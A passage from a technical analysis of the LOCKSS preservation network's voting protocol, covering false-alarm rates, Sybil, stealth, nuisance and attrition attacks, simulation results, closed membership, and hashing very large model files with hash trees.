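According to Giuli and colleagues, the LOCKSS designers based the quorum of ten and the limit of three dissenters on experience with earlier versions of the test system, rather than on a calculation like this one. Maniatis and colleagues acknowledge that they had not worked out how to set the parameters optimally. Ten and three are therefore a reasonable starting point for a similar network, but operators of a network with a different pool, threat or polling schedule should recalculate them.

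### How often random damage raises an alarm

Maniatis and colleagues simulated 1,000 peers for 20 years with no attacker, 20 times for each setting. They varied the average time between undetected faults at each peer from five to ten years. At the highest rate of damage, one fault every five years, the network had one false alarm every 44 days on average, or about one every 120 years for each peer. The rough estimate above gives one every 66 days across the network, which is reasonably close given that the simulation also included busy peers and delayed polls.

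The designers assumed a damage rate far above the one they had observed. In more than 200 machine-years of the test deployment, they knew of only one machine where such faults had affected polls. At one fault per 200 machine-years, the same estimate gives at least 300,000 years between false alarms across the whole network. A rate based on a single fault is very uncertain, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as one per 36 machine-years, which would still give about 370 years between false alarms.

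If real disks are anything like this reliable, independent disk faults will almost never cause a divided vote, so the operator should suspect an attack or a fault that affects many copies in the same way. Rosenthal and colleagues describe one cause of disagreement that involves no tampering and became more common as the web changed. Publishers' sites insert the subscriber's name, a download date or a list of citing papers into their pages, so libraries can collect different files from the same address. LOCKSS software filters out such material before comparing copies, but a filter that misses some of it could make many votes from honest libraries disagree at once.

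Neither the simulation nor the test deployment measures how often this kind of common cause would raise an alarm. The 40,000 polls that the LOCKSS team recorded on the CLOCKSS network don't provide this rate either, because the count includes only polls that finished successfully.

### The three alarms

Maniatis and colleagues designed three alarms, each of which calls for a different kind of investigation.

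| Alarm | What triggers it | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive poll | More than D votes on each side | Contact the other institutions, compare the files, find the cause, and repair or block any compromised machines |
| Suspected spoofing | Conflicting replies from more than three invited peers in one poll | Check the network around the machine and remove any compromised device |
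| Too long without a quorum | No poll reaches Q valid votes for several polling intervals | Check whether the machine is too slow or someone is flooding the network with requests |

An inconclusive poll does not establish which version is right, even if the vote is 16 to four. The poller also can't tell whether the four dissenters hold the same file, but a person can quickly find out by obtaining the files. Four different corrupted files suggest failing disks, while four identical false ones suggest an attacker or a shared software fault.

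The spoofing alarm concerns forged network messages. An attacker on the same local network as the poller may be able to answer an invitation in another library's name. If the real library replies too, the two answers conflict. A single conflict may be a fault, so the poller raises the alarm only when it has dropped more than three peers for this reason in a single poll. Putting the LOCKSS machine on its own section of the network makes an alarm easier to investigate, because there are fewer other devices to check.

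The simulations set the limit for the third alarm at three polling intervals, or about nine months. A library whose computer can no longer keep up may need a faster machine. If the computer's logs contain large numbers of poll requests from unfamiliar peers, the operator may be able to trace the source and block it.

All three alarms depend on somebody responding. Maniatis and colleagues warn that a significant rate of false alarms would make the system useless, because each one takes staff time. Very rare alarms are also a problem, because a librarian who expects one every 120 years will probably never have dealt with one and may not know whom to call. Across 1,000 libraries, the same rate produces about eight alarms a year, so a shared support team could build up experience that no single library would have.

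### Byzantine agreement and quorum systems

A fault is called Byzantine if the faulty machine may do anything, including giving different answers to different machines in its group. Byzantine agreement methods let the group reach one decision despite such faults. In the classic version, a group of n machines can tolerate f faulty ones if n is at least 3f + 1, so ten machines can tolerate three faulty ones.

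The guarantee comes from overlapping quorums. Suppose every decision needs the support of seven of the ten machines. Any two sets of seven share at least four machines, at most three of which can be faulty. At least one non-faulty machine is therefore in both sets, and it will not support two contradictory decisions.

A LOCKSS poll with ten votes and D = 3 also needs seven votes on one side, but this doesn't provide the same guarantee. The Byzantine guarantee holds only while no more than three machines in the whole group are faulty. The ten LOCKSS voters are a sample from a much larger pool, and nothing prevents seven of them from being malign.

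Maniatis and colleagues chose sampling because they could not assume any fixed limit on the attacker's resources and because their network was too large for every member to communicate with every other. If each of 1,000 members sends a message to all the others, a single round takes 999,000 messages. A LOCKSS poller invites only 20 peers to its inner circle. Giuli and colleagues accept that Byzantine methods offer stronger guarantees but consider them poorly suited to large numbers of replicas.

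A ten-machine Byzantine group is safe with three faulty members and has no guarantee with four. A sampled poll is never completely safe, but its risk rises gradually as more of the pool becomes malign. With 20 votes and D = 3, the chance of a silent overturn is 2.8 in a million when a third of the pool is malign, 0.13% when half is, and 6% when two thirds are.

A Byzantine group also makes one decision for all its members, whereas a LOCKSS poll informs only the library that called it, so two libraries can reach different conclusions on the same day. Libraries can accept this because a preserved file is not supposed to change, which leaves them no updates to put in order.

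A dozen institutions that know one another gain little from sampling, because each can ask all the others and avoid the risk of an unrepresentative sample. If they can also justify a firm limit on how many members an attacker could control, a Byzantine method will give them a guarantee instead of a probability.

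## Attackers who join or capture the voters

The chance of a silent overturn depends on the malign share of the pool from which a poller draws its voters. For a LOCKSS peer, that pool is its own reference list of about 60 peers, whose malign share may be quite different from the network's. If an attacker controls a third of the network but has filled two thirds of one peer's list, a 20-vote poll by that peer has a 6% chance of a silent overturn. The chance would be 2.8 in a million if the list matched the network. Choosing voters at random from a mostly malign list doesn't help, because the sample will usually be mostly malign too.

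### One party with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many different parties. LOCKSS is an easy target because its peers recognise one another only by network address, and addresses are cheap. Maniatis and colleagues assume that the attacker can buy or forge as many addresses as it needs. The key exchange at the start of each poll does not stop the attacker from using addresses it has paid for.

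The fresh challenge in each poll does not expose the fake identities either, because an attacker can compute votes for a thousand of them from a single copy. The number of votes therefore does not show how many copies exist.

A new identity has no influence until it is on a peer's reference list. The attacker's foothold is the share of a loyal peer's reference list that malign peers occupy. To gain an initial foothold, the attacker takes over machines that other libraries already know, by exploiting a software flaw or pressuring the people who run them. In slides for a Duke University talk, Maniatis, Baker and colleagues (2004) list bribery and "broken kneecaps" among the possible methods.

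The attacker then expands its foothold through the nominations that voters make before each vote. Malign voters nominate only their allies, while loyal voters pick at random from their own reference lists and so nominate some malign peers by accident. If malign peers make up a third of every reference list, the malign nominations include all of those from the malign third of voters and a third of those from the loyal two thirds. The total is 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/3), or about 56% of all nominations.

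More generally, if the foothold is f, the malign share of nominations is 2f − f². If nominations were the only source of new entries, the foothold would rise from 33% to 56% after the lists had turned over completely, to 80% after a second turnover, and to 96% after a third. A poller removes ten of its 60 or so entries after a typical poll, so each turnover would take at least a year and a half. According to the Duke slides, researchers had recently named this kind of takeover an Eclipse attack.

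### Years of good behaviour

The stealth attacker wants to spread a false version without causing an alarm. Its malign peers begin by lurking, which means they vote for the true file, supply good repairs and call their own polls. During this phase they differ from loyal peers only in whom they nominate.

The attack begins when the foothold is large enough. Even then, the malign peers vote for the true file in most polls, and vote for the altered version only in polls that meet the conditions for a silent overturn.

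The malign peers can choose their polls this carefully because they share everything they know and can delay their decision. In the simulation, the attacker counts the voters and chooses a version only when the first malign vote is due to begin. Calling a poll takes the attacker less effort than it takes a library, because the attacker doesn't care about the result and never checks the votes.

Maniatis and colleagues suggest making voters commit to a version earlier. The poller could ask each peer for the hash of a few randomly chosen bytes of the file, and later check that the full vote matches the same version. The attacker would then have to pick a version before knowing how the poll would turn out. They did not include this defence in their simulations. If the attacker has changed only one sentence in a year's run of a journal, a few random bytes will almost certainly be the same in both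 versions, so the malign peer can still decide later which version to vote for.

### Proofs of computational effort

Creating a false identity in LOCKSS takes almost no effort, so the designers tried to make one hard to maintain. Every invitation and vote must include proof of a set amount of computation, tied to that poll's fresh challenge.

The technique comes from a scheme that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed against email spam. Both sides hold the same table of random data, which at about a gigabyte is too large for a processor's fast cache. To produce a proof, a peer picks a starting number, which together with the challenge determines a path through the table. Each step requires a slow fetch from main memory. The peer then computes a value from what it found along the path. If the value ends in the required number of zero bits, the starting number is the proof. Otherwise the peer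 tries another.

If the value must end in two zero bits, one path in four succeeds, so a peer needs four attempts on average. Whoever checks the proof has to follow only the successful path. The designers preferred this method to a test of processor speed because memory speed varies much less between computers, which reduces the advantage of an attacker with fast machines.

The table gives the computing time for one invited peer in the simulations, where hashing the file takes 120 seconds.

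| Step | Who does the work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the proof for the invitation | Poller | 800 seconds |
| Check that proof | Voter | 200 seconds |
| Hash the file and produce the proofs for the vote | Voter | 600 seconds |
| Check a vote that agrees | Poller | 240 seconds |
| Check a vote that disagrees | Poller | 120 seconds |

Honest libraries have to do this extra work too. A voter spends 800 seconds on a poll when hashing the file would take 120, and a poller spends 1,040 seconds on each voter that agrees. Both times grow with the time it takes to hash the file, so the extra work would be a bigger problem for large weight files.

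The proofs are a weak barrier against an attacker who cares about only one file. Suppose the attacker controls a third of 1,000 peers and has a foothold of 50%. The 667 loyal peers each call four polls a year, with about ten malign voters in every inner circle. The attacker must therefore produce roughly 27,000 votes a year at 800 seconds each, which would take one PC like those in the simulation about eight months. Calling polls as often as a loyal peer would take about another eight months of computing. Two PCs could do most of this work, although they might not deliver all the votes on time, and the attacker could also use the 333 machines it has already taken over.

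An attacker would need roughly 300 PCs to keep up the pretence for all 210 journal volumes on a typical library's machine. That might deter a small group, but the designers considered an internet worm running on tens of thousands of other people's computers a credible threat. They gave the simulated stealth attacker unlimited computing power, so the resistance they found in those simulations must have come from defences other than the need for computing power.

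### Waiting for the victim

A loyal peer calls polls on its own schedule and changes its reference list only after a poll, so an attacker has about four chances a year at each library to enlarge its foothold or replace the file.

New identities have to wait even longer, because they must first cast a correct vote in the outer circle. The poller then draws 20 voters for the inner circle from a list of about 60, so a newcomer has roughly a one in three chance of joining it in each later poll. About a fifth of newcomers aren't drawn within four polls, and the poller drops them from the list.

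This slow schedule also slows honest repairs. It provides no lasting protection against an attacker with enough patience, and the Duke slides allow for one who takes 30 years to change the historical record. An attacker who breaks into a library's machine can change the file there at once, without waiting for a poll. The slow pace is meant to give other libraries time to notice before the altered version reaches most of them.

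### Removing peers after they vote

Because the poller drops ten inner-circle voters after each successful poll, even a malign peer that always votes correctly will probably lose its place eventually. To return, it must be nominated again and do the work of another outer-circle vote.

This defence can also help the attacker, because a library that keeps removing voters needs a steady supply of new ones, and malign peers readily provide nominations. An ally can nominate a malign peer that has just been removed. Loyal peers can do the same for one another, but they choose their nominations at random, without knowing which peers have been removed. Without another source of new entries, frequent removal would turn the list over faster and let the attacker's foothold grow.

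### Adding peers known outside the system

The other source is the friends list. The designers use "churn" to mean copying friends into the reference list after a poll. They measure it as a share of the reference list, so 10% churn adds at most six friends to a list of 60.

Churn works because the attacker can fill the nominations with allies but cannot edit the friends list. An attacker who has taken over a third of the network has probably also taken over about a third of a typical library's friends, but that is still a smaller share than among the nominees.

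This limits the foothold, f. Suppose half the new entries come from nominations and half from the friends list, and the attacker controls a share s of the network. The malign share of new entries is then (2f − f²)/2 + s/2. The foothold stops growing when this share equals f, which happens when f² = s. An attacker who controls a third of the network therefore ends up with a foothold of 58%.

For an attacker with 20% of the network, the formula gives a foothold of 45%. Maniatis and colleagues report an example in which attackers of this size reached average footholds of 40 to 55%. The formula is less accurate for small attackers. It gives 28% for an attacker with 8% of the network, but such an attacker eventually reached 40% in the simulations, even with a churn of 10%. The formula assumes that half the new entries are friends, which is probably too high.

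Churn takes some staff time, because someone has to keep the friends list up to date. It also makes a library's voters easier to predict, so an attacker could find out which institutions the library works with and break into those. According to the Duke slides, relying heavily on friends limits Sybil attacks, which use false identities, but gives attackers obvious targets. The slides recommend a balance between friends and strangers but give no formula for finding one.

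### Thirty simulated years

To test these defences together, Maniatis and colleagues simulated 1,000 peers that all held the same file. Each peer began with 29 friends, 80% of them from its own cluster of 30 peers, to imitate institutions that mostly know their neighbours. At the start, the attacker took over between 1% and 40% of the peers. It had unlimited computing power and as many network addresses as it needed, and it knew exactly how many loyal voters would take part in each poll.

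The team simulated lurking and attacking separately. In the 20-year lurking runs, they recorded how large a foothold the attacker could gain and how quickly. The attacking runs started from footholds of 40% or more that the lurking runs had shown to be possible, and lasted ten years or until the first inconclusive-poll alarm. The team varied churn from 2% to 10% and ran every combination of settings with 20 random seeds.

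They called the damage irrecoverable if malign peers and loyal peers with the altered file together made up more than half the network. This is a demanding test for the defenders, because the machines the attacker takes over at the start count as lost. An attacker who begins with 34% of the network has to alter the file on just over 160 of the 660 loyal peers before an alarm. One who begins with 40% has to alter it on just over 100 of 600.

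With a churn of 10%, attackers with up to 34% of the peers never caused irrecoverable damage. With 35% or more, they succeeded in at most 12% of runs. Lower churn made attacks much easier. At 4%, attackers could cause irrecoverable damage once they controlled about 23% of the peers. In the worst case, with low churn and 40% of the peers, they succeeded in 63% of runs, and an alarm came in time in the other 37%.

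Small attackers did little damage, even after a long wait. At a churn of 10%, an attacker with 8% of the peers lurked for more than 16 years to reach a foothold of 40%. It then attacked for a year and damaged 0.8% of the copies, or eight libraries out of 1,000.

The 34% limit is less certain than it looks. If 20 runs with different seeds all end without irrecoverable damage, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). The Duke slides describe a version of the experiment with about 200 runs per data point, which would reduce that upper limit to 1.5%. The slides overstate the result by calling preservation "guaranteed" up to 35%. A simulation can't guarantee that, and some attacks succeeded at 35% in the 2003 results.

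In their results, Maniatis and colleagues also estimate that an attacker with 34% of the peers, at 10% churn, would raise a reader's chance of getting a bad copy by 2.7 percentage points from its level just after the takeover. In their introduction, they put the increase at no more than 3.5% for an attacker with a third of the peers. They do not explain the difference, but the larger figure may cover other settings, such as lower churn, or come from an earlier set of runs. The 2.7-point figure is better to use because they state the conditions that produced it.

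Both figures measure only the increase caused by the voting attack. If all the machines the attacker took over give readers the altered file, readers already have a 34% chance of getting it before the voting attack begins, and the attack raises this to about 37%. Polls among libraries can limit the spread of a false version, but they don't protect a reader whose own library the attacker controls.

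With a churn of 10%, attackers did the most harm to readers by starting when their foothold reached 50%. Waiting longer made the attack stronger, but until they attacked, their machines kept supplying readers with good copies.

### Assumptions behind the 34% limit

The simulation starts with the attacker controlling at most 40% of the peers. Maniatis and colleagues justify such a limit by assuming that libraries run several independently written versions of the software, so that one flaw exposes only some of them. If all the libraries ran the same program, a single flaw could give the attacker the whole network immediately. Two programs would not be enough, because at least half the libraries would use the more popular one. Keeping each program's share below 34% would take at least three programs, with the libraries spread almost evenly among them.

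The software on LOCKSS networks doesn't appear to vary much. According to a LOCKSS guide, version 2 is a rewrite of version 1 with a different structure, and a network can run both at once because they use the same audit and repair protocol. A mixed network therefore has some protection against flaws in one version's code, but none against flaws in the shared protocol. The same organisation produces both versions, so an attacker who compromised it might reach every machine.

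The simulation also keeps the same set of malign peers for up to 30 years. This favours the attacker in one respect, since real libraries replace old computers and repair security flaws. But it also leaves out attackers who find a second flaw later. An attacker with 20% of the peers could lurk until the foothold was large, then take over another 20% just before attacking. According to the Duke slides, a worm might briefly capture a majority of the network, a far larger share than in any of these simulations.

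Maniatis and colleagues did not show that their attacker used the best possible strategy. The simulated attacker acted only when success was certain, but a bolder one might accept a small risk of an alarm in exchange for faster progress. The team also left out attackers who interfere with loyal voters' network traffic. Such an attacker could silence some loyal voters, leaving a larger share of malign voters in a sample. The Duke slides list future work on a combined attack, in which someone floods the network while trying to replace a file.

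The results are cautious because the simulated attacker has perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power, while a real attacker would make mistakes. But a flaw common to all peers would make the limit irrelevant, because the attacker would start well above it. The simulation therefore supports the claim that, if something else keeps an attacker below about a third of the peers, sampling and churn can prevent that share from growing into control of the archive.

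The size of the network matters too. LOCKSS reported only 80 libraries in its global network in 2024. A reference list of 60 would include most of them, leaving few unfamiliar loyal peers to nominate, while the attacker could still invent as many new identities as needed. The results also assume that people respond properly to an alarm, because each attack run ended at the first one.

### From the simulations to working networks

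It is unclear whether any library ever used the full set of defences. Maniatis and colleagues planned to move their protocol to the deployed system shortly after the 2003 paper. According to the Duke slides, more than 100 libraries were using LOCKSS in November 2004, still without the new protocol, which was due to be deployed by the end of that year. Both sources predate the planned deployment, so they cannot confirm that it happened, and the 2005 redesign changed the protocol again.

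Later descriptions of LOCKSS do not establish whether it uses proofs of effort. LOCKSS says that its protocol prevents peers from faking results and allows repairs only above certain levels of agreement. A network could do both without proofs of effort, since fresh challenges already prevent peers from reusing old answers. CLOCKSS left out the defences against fake identities, so its successful polls do not show how effort proofs or open nominations would perform.

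No public evidence shows that proofs of effort or open discovery of new voters ever protected a production network. Anyone using them would be relying on a design and simulations rather than 20 years of experience. Polling and repair have a much better record in practice.

### Closed membership

LOCKSS networks are usually closed, according to its technical documentation, meaning that the members all know one another and work only among themselves. This prevents the easiest form of Sybil attack, in which an attacker creates many new voters. The attacker must instead break into existing members' systems, steal their credentials or persuade the group to admit a false institution.

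The attacker may still need only a few machines. Suppose a network has 12 members and uses the simulation's quorum of ten and limit of three dissenters. An attacker who controls seven of the 11 members a poller can ask can silently overturn the poll if one of the four loyal voters fails to respond. Controlling eight is enough even if every loyal voter responds. In a network of 1,000, a third of the peers would be 333 machines. The closed network is safer only if breaking into seven carefully run institutions is harder than breaking into hundreds of cheap, unattended PCs.

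Staff who vet applicants therefore need to check that each one is a real institution, that it obtained the files itself and that it controls its own machine. This role also makes staff a target, because someone who deceives or bribes them can bring in false members. A membership fee would not be much of a barrier, since 100 memberships at the global network's lowest rate of $26 would cost $2,600 a year.

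Real institutions can also depend on one another more than the membership list shows. LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes its peers as "mutually-distrusting", but reports that in a growing number of communities, such as the MetaArchive Cooperative and WestVault, a few partners run the machines for everyone else. If four institutions run the machines for 40, the network has at most four independent voters.

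Common tools create a similar dependence. CLOCKSS uses one monitoring system to watch the disks on all its production machines, through a small program installed on each. This is a sensible way to notice failing disks quickly, but a serious flaw in that program could expose all 12 machines at once, even though separate institutions host them. Operators deciding how many malign voters a network can tolerate should count machines that share an administrator or remote access as one voter.

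## Attacks on the alarms and on the voters' time

An attacker can defeat polling without altering a file or winning a vote. In a nuisance attack, the attacker raises so many alarms that staff stop investigating them. In an attrition attack, the attacker keeps voters so busy that polls fail for lack of a quorum, and damaged or altered files go unnoticed. Either attack could make later tampering easier.

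### Raising false alarms

Causing a false alarm takes far fewer malign voters than silently replacing the file. With 20 votes and D = 3, four malign votes make a poll inconclusive, while a silent replacement takes 17. The malign voters wait until they know how many of them the poller has invited. If there are at least four, they vote for a bogus file. Otherwise they vote for the true one and keep their places on the reference list.

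The attacker can trigger the spoofing alarm by having four malign peers in one poll each send the poller two conflicting replies. The library's staff then search their own network for a nonexistent intruder.

Maniatis and colleagues simulated a nuisance attacker who had taken over between 1 and 64 of 1,000 peers and had the computing power of 1 to 128 machines. They ran each combination 12 times, stopping at the first alarm anywhere in the network or after three simulated years. With a few peers, the attacker took about six months to raise an alarm, and some attacks never raised one. Extra computing power made no difference, because the attacker had to wait for loyal peers to call polls. With many peers, the first alarm came quickly.

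The team considered this suitable behaviour, since a large takeover should set off an alarm. But one false alarm does not discredit a system, and the simulation did not measure how many more would follow. As a rough estimate, if the reference lists reflect the network as a whole, an attacker with 64 peers will have at least four malign voters in about 3.6% of 20-vote polls. The 936 loyal peers call about 3,700 polls a year, so the attacker could raise about 130 alarms a year. Random damage caused about eight a year at the highest rate simulated.

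If each investigation took two working days, 130 alarms would occupy more than one full-time employee. The attack is expensive for the attacker only if staff use the alarms to find and block malign peers.

### Keeping the voters busy

The attrition attacker calls polls as fast as possible and invites only loyal peers. It never votes, and it can use a new identity for every poll. In the 2003 design, the only limit on this attack was how fast the attacker could compute the proofs of effort that voters demand.

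That limit was weak because, in the simulations, a peer that accepted an invitation took part in no other poll until that one ended, even while it was idle. A PC could produce a proof in 800 seconds, or 27 in six hours. If each proof tied up a voter for six hours, about the length of a normal poll, 60 PCs could occupy about 1,600 voters.

The simulated attack needed about 60 machines to stop 1,000 peers from reaching a quorum. (Giuli and colleagues later put the number at about 50.) The peers raised an alarm after three polling intervals, or about nine months. An attacker with few resources could also target one library and keep it from holding a successful poll for about nine months.

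Maniatis and colleagues argued that nine months was soon enough to repair random damage. Even at one fault per peer every five years, only about 14% of copies would be damaged by then, leaving a large majority intact. This argument does not cover deliberate tampering, because if someone had altered a library's file just before the attack, readers could have received the false version for nine months. The team called the protocol's performance against attrition "inadequate" and made improving it one of their two immediate goals.

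### Limiting invitations from strangers

The 2005 redesign by Giuli and colleagues controls which invitations a peer will consider. For each artifact, a peer grades every other peer it has dealt with. A peer is in credit if it has supplied more votes than it has received, in debt if it has supplied fewer, and even otherwise. Breaking off a poll partway puts a peer in debt immediately, and good grades decay over time.

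A peer considers invitations from peers that are in credit or even, if it has time in its schedule. It randomly discards 80% of invitations from peers in debt and 90% of those from strangers. Because the rate is higher for strangers, an attacker gains nothing by abandoning an identity in debt for a new one. After admitting one invitation from a stranger or a peer in debt, the peer rejects all others from both groups for 24 hours.

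The designers based these limits on how often a peer invites others. A peer needs about 30 votes for each of its own polls, so it should expect to consider about 30 invitations every three months. The daily limit lets in up to 90 more from strangers and peers in debt, for a total of 120. A thousand fake identities can't get more of these 90 invitations accepted for consideration than one very persistent identity could.

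The limit also lets an attacker shut out honest newcomers by sending a stream of worthless invitations that use up each day's place. To counter this, voters can introduce other peers to the poller, and an introduced peer can skip the random discards and the daily limit once. Without introductions, pollers under attack relied almost entirely on their friends lists for voters, which made the voters easy to predict.

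Peers also keep to their own polling rate when polls fail, because polling more often would add to the congestion and polling less often would help the attacker. As a result, a library may need several polling intervals to recover from a serious storage failure unless someone intervenes.

### Collecting votes at different times

The 2003 design needed ten voters to be free at once. If an attack keeps each peer busy 90% of the time, a poller that tries all 60 peers on its reference list at once has only a 7% chance of finding ten free. If it instead asks 20 peers at ten separate times each, every peer has a 65% chance of being free at least once, and the poller has about a 95% chance of getting ten votes. The redesign therefore spreads each poll over most of the three months, though these figures assume that peers are busy at independent times.

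If the poller contacts voters in a random order over several months, an attacker also cannot easily tell which machines to flood with traffic, according to 2004 Duke slides by Maniatis and colleagues.

### Making an abandoned poll expensive

Effort balancing means that whoever asks for work must do at least as much work as the request causes. The 2003 design already applied this to completed polls, but an attacker could invite a voter, let it reserve time and then disappear. In the 2005 design, the invitation itself must contain proof that the poller has done 20% of its total work.

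A voter discards four in five invitations from a peer in debt, so the peer must send five on average to have one considered. By then an attacker has put in as much effort as one complete, honest poll would take. An attacker that never sends the receipt for checking a vote falls back into debt.

These costs do not stop an attacker with unlimited computing power, so the limits on admission have to do that.

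### Simulated attacks on the 2005 design

Giuli and colleagues simulated two years of activity among 100 loyal peers and ran each setting three times. Every peer held the same 50 to 600 artifacts of half a gigabyte each and used the 2003 settings for the polling interval, quorum and agreement threshold. The attacker had unlimited identities and computing power and could see the loyal peers' schedules. It stayed outside the network, so loyal peers never invited it to vote.

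The team tested three kinds of attack. The first tried to trigger the daily limit with worthless invitations that took little effort to make. The second sent invitations with valid proofs as fast as voters would admit them. The third cut the victims' network connections for 1 to 180 days, restored them for 30 days, and repeated the cycle.

The table shows the strongest results for peers with 600 artifacts. Each simulated disk held 50 artifacts and had one block damaged every five years, so a given artifact was damaged about once in 250 years. The last column gives a rough average for how long damage lasted, calculated by multiplying the share of damaged copies by 250 years.

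| Attack | Copies damaged at any time | Effort per successful poll | Average time before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.052% | Normal | 47 days |
| Worthless invitations to all peers for two years | 0.059% | 1.33 times normal | 54 days |
| Invitations with valid proofs, taking full part in each poll | 0.062% | 2.49 times normal | 57 days |
| All peers cut off for 180 days at a time | 0.35% | 6,700 times normal | About 10 months |

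The defences worked well against attacks that used the protocol. Even the flood of valid invitations raised the average computing load only from 9% to 21% and lengthened the time between successful polls by about 10%. The attacker did best by following the protocol in full, which required about as much effort from the attacker as from the defenders. The daily limit was important. When the team shortened the 24-hour wait to one hour, the load on peers with only 50 artifacts rose from 2% to 21%.

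Cutting network connections did much more harm, but the attacks had to last more than 30 days to make successful polls ten times less frequent. The designers conclude that such an attack must stop all communication, target all peers and continue for months. Their results are slightly less favourable, since cutting off 70% of the peers damaged almost as many copies as cutting off all of them. They considered attacks on this scale far beyond anything seen in practice, but based that judgement on measurements published in 2001.

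The designers called the worst result, 0.35% of copies damaged, tolerable, but it is low mainly because the simulated disks rarely failed. For tampering, the time before repair is more useful, and it rose from about seven weeks to about ten months. To deceive one library's readers, an attacker could also alter that library's file and block only its connection, without disconnecting 70 peers. The library's polls would stop, but local readers could still open the false copy.

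An attacker can stop polls more easily in a small network. Suppose a network has 12 machines and a quorum of ten voters. If an attacker disconnects two machines, each of the other ten can reach only nine voters, and every poll fails. A small network therefore needs a lower quorum or an early warning when members become unreachable.

### Investigating a disputed poll

After a disputed 20-vote poll, the poller's staff may have to contact 20 institutions. They also have to consider innocent causes. CLOCKSS's *Threats and Mitigations* says that communication errors may be random, caused by heavy load or part of a denial-of-service attack, and that the LOCKSS team treats every threat as a possible security problem.

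The votes are useful evidence. The running hashes in a 2005 vote show where the voter's file first differs from the poller's. A 2003 vote locates the difference less precisely because its last round covers about half the file.

If the poller has saved the votes and their random values, staff can obtain a suspicious copy from one institution and repeat the calculations on it to find out which other voters held the same version. If a vote does not match the file that the voter now produces, the voter may have lied, or its file may have changed since the poll.

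This evidence can't prove to an outsider who cast a vote, because LOCKSS peers have no permanent keys to sign with. A poller could have invented the vote, and a voter could deny having sent it. A nuisance attacker can exploit this by voting for corrupt content and then showing investigators a perfect copy. Staff may find intact files everywhere and wrongly blame a software bug. A closed network whose members have certificates could require signed votes, which would make such denials harder.

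### How long tampering can go unseen

If someone alters a file at a random moment and the holder polls at regular intervals, the next poll comes half an interval later on average. If an attacker prevents every poll from reaching a quorum, the remaining safeguard is the alarm after three intervals. The table gives these delays for three schedules.

| Polling interval | Average wait | Longest wait if polls succeed | Alarm if no poll succeeds | Artifacts one PC can handle |
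|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 45 days | 90 days | 9 months | About 210 |
| One week | 3.5 days | 7 days | 3 weeks | 16 |
| One day | 12 hours | 24 hours | 3 days | 2 |

The poll itself adds almost six hours under the 2003 settings, so daily polling would detect a change after about 18 hours on average. The last column uses the 2003 effort figures, with 20 voters and two minutes to hash the file, and excludes the outer circle. A closed network without proofs of effort could handle about eight times as many artifacts.

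More frequent polls also give attackers more opportunities. An attacker that controls a third of a 1,000-peer network would wait about 130 years for its first silent overturn if peers polled quarterly, about ten years if they polled weekly, and about a year and a half if they polled daily. The nuisance attacker with 64 peers could raise more than 30 alarms a day with daily polls, compared with 130 a year with quarterly ones. A network that polls daily should therefore use a larger sample or a lower D, or require a person to approve each repair.

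A strictly regular schedule also lets an attacker who knows it alter a file after one poll and restore it before the next. LOCKSS peers vary their polling dates partly for this reason. But too much randomness lengthens the wait before a change is checked. According to CLOCKSS, each machine chooses the next artifact to check at random. If every artifact is equally likely to be chosen and each is checked every 100 days on average, the average wait is 100 days, compared with 50 on a regular schedule, and about 5% of changes go unchecked for more than 300 days.

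Other holders may have evidence of the change much sooner. In the 2003 design, a peer receives about as many invitations as it sends, or 20 per artifact every three months. A library with an altered file would therefore cast a dissenting vote about every four or five days, but pollers do not tell dissenters that their votes differed. Telling them could shorten detection from weeks to days. But if a peer responded by calling an extra poll, outsiders could control how often it polled. If it alerted its staff, a nuisance attacker could send the staff false warnings.

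## Checking very large files: full hashes, hash trees and spot checks

The LOCKSS simulations use a file that takes two minutes to hash. At 1 GB per second, a machine can hash 120 GB in that time, which is enough for many released models but not the largest. A model with 500 billion parameters stored at two bytes each fills 1 TB. Hashing it once at the same speed takes about 17 minutes, and a poll takes many times longer than a single hash.

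### The cost of polling on one terabyte

Maniatis and colleagues express the work in a poll as multiples of S, the time it takes to hash the file once. The poller spends about 8.7 S on each voter that agrees, and the voter spends about 6.7 S. For the 1 TB file, a poller with 20 agreeing voters therefore works for about 48 hours, and each voter works for just under two hours.

A library could accept a two-day wait. If a PC spent half its time on its own polls, it could check about 22 such files every three months. But a company that wants to check a model before using it can't wait that long.

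Proofs of effort take up most of the 48 hours. They make false identities require a lot of computation. An open network can't keep them at the level that suits a journal, because an invitation that took little computation could then make a voter hash a terabyte for nothing. A closed network can drop them. Each voter then hashes its file once, and the poller hashes its own file once for every vote, which takes the poller 5.6 hours for 20 votes.

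The table assumes 20 voters that all agree, a hashing speed of 1 GB per second and no outer circle.

| File size | One hash | Poller, 2003 design | Each voter, 2003 design | Poller without effort proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 GB | 16 seconds | 46 minutes | 2 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 100 GB | 100 seconds | 4.8 hours | 11 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1 TB | 17 minutes | 48 hours | 1.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

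### One read for all the votes

The poller still has to compute 20 different hashes, because each vote depends on a different nonce, but it can read the file once and feed each part to all 20 hashes. With 20 free processor cores and a disk that reads 1 GB per second, the count takes about 17 minutes. Reading the file once doesn't reduce the computation, so a machine with four free cores needs about 1.4 hours. The poller must also have all the nonces before it starts reading. The 2005 design allows this, because the poller collects votes for weeks and hashes its own file only at the end.

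The nonce has to come before the file in the hash input. A function such as SHA-256 processes its input in order and carries forward a short internal state. If the nonce came last, the poller could save the state reached at the end of the file and finish all 20 hashes from there almost instantly. But a voter could also save that state, delete the file and go on voting.

If each voter recorded the file's digest when it first obtained the file, a company checking a new download may not need the voters to reread their copies. The company can hash its own copy once and compare the result with those records. An intruder who later altered a voter's file, but not the recorded digest, would not affect the result. The check takes the company 17 minutes and the voters almost no time. But a saved digest doesn't prove that a voter ever had a good copy, or still has one to offer as a repair.

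### Finding the difference with a hash tree

A single digest shows that two copies differ, but not where. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, can also locate the difference. To build one, the holder divides the file into blocks and hashes each one, then joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair. The holder repeats the pairing until one digest remains, called the root, which depends on every block.

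Suppose two holders have eight-block files that differ only in block 6. Their roots don't match, so they compare the two digests just below. Only the digest for blocks 5 to 8 differs, so they compare the two digests under it. Of these, only the digest for blocks 5 and 6 differs. One more comparison identifies block 6.

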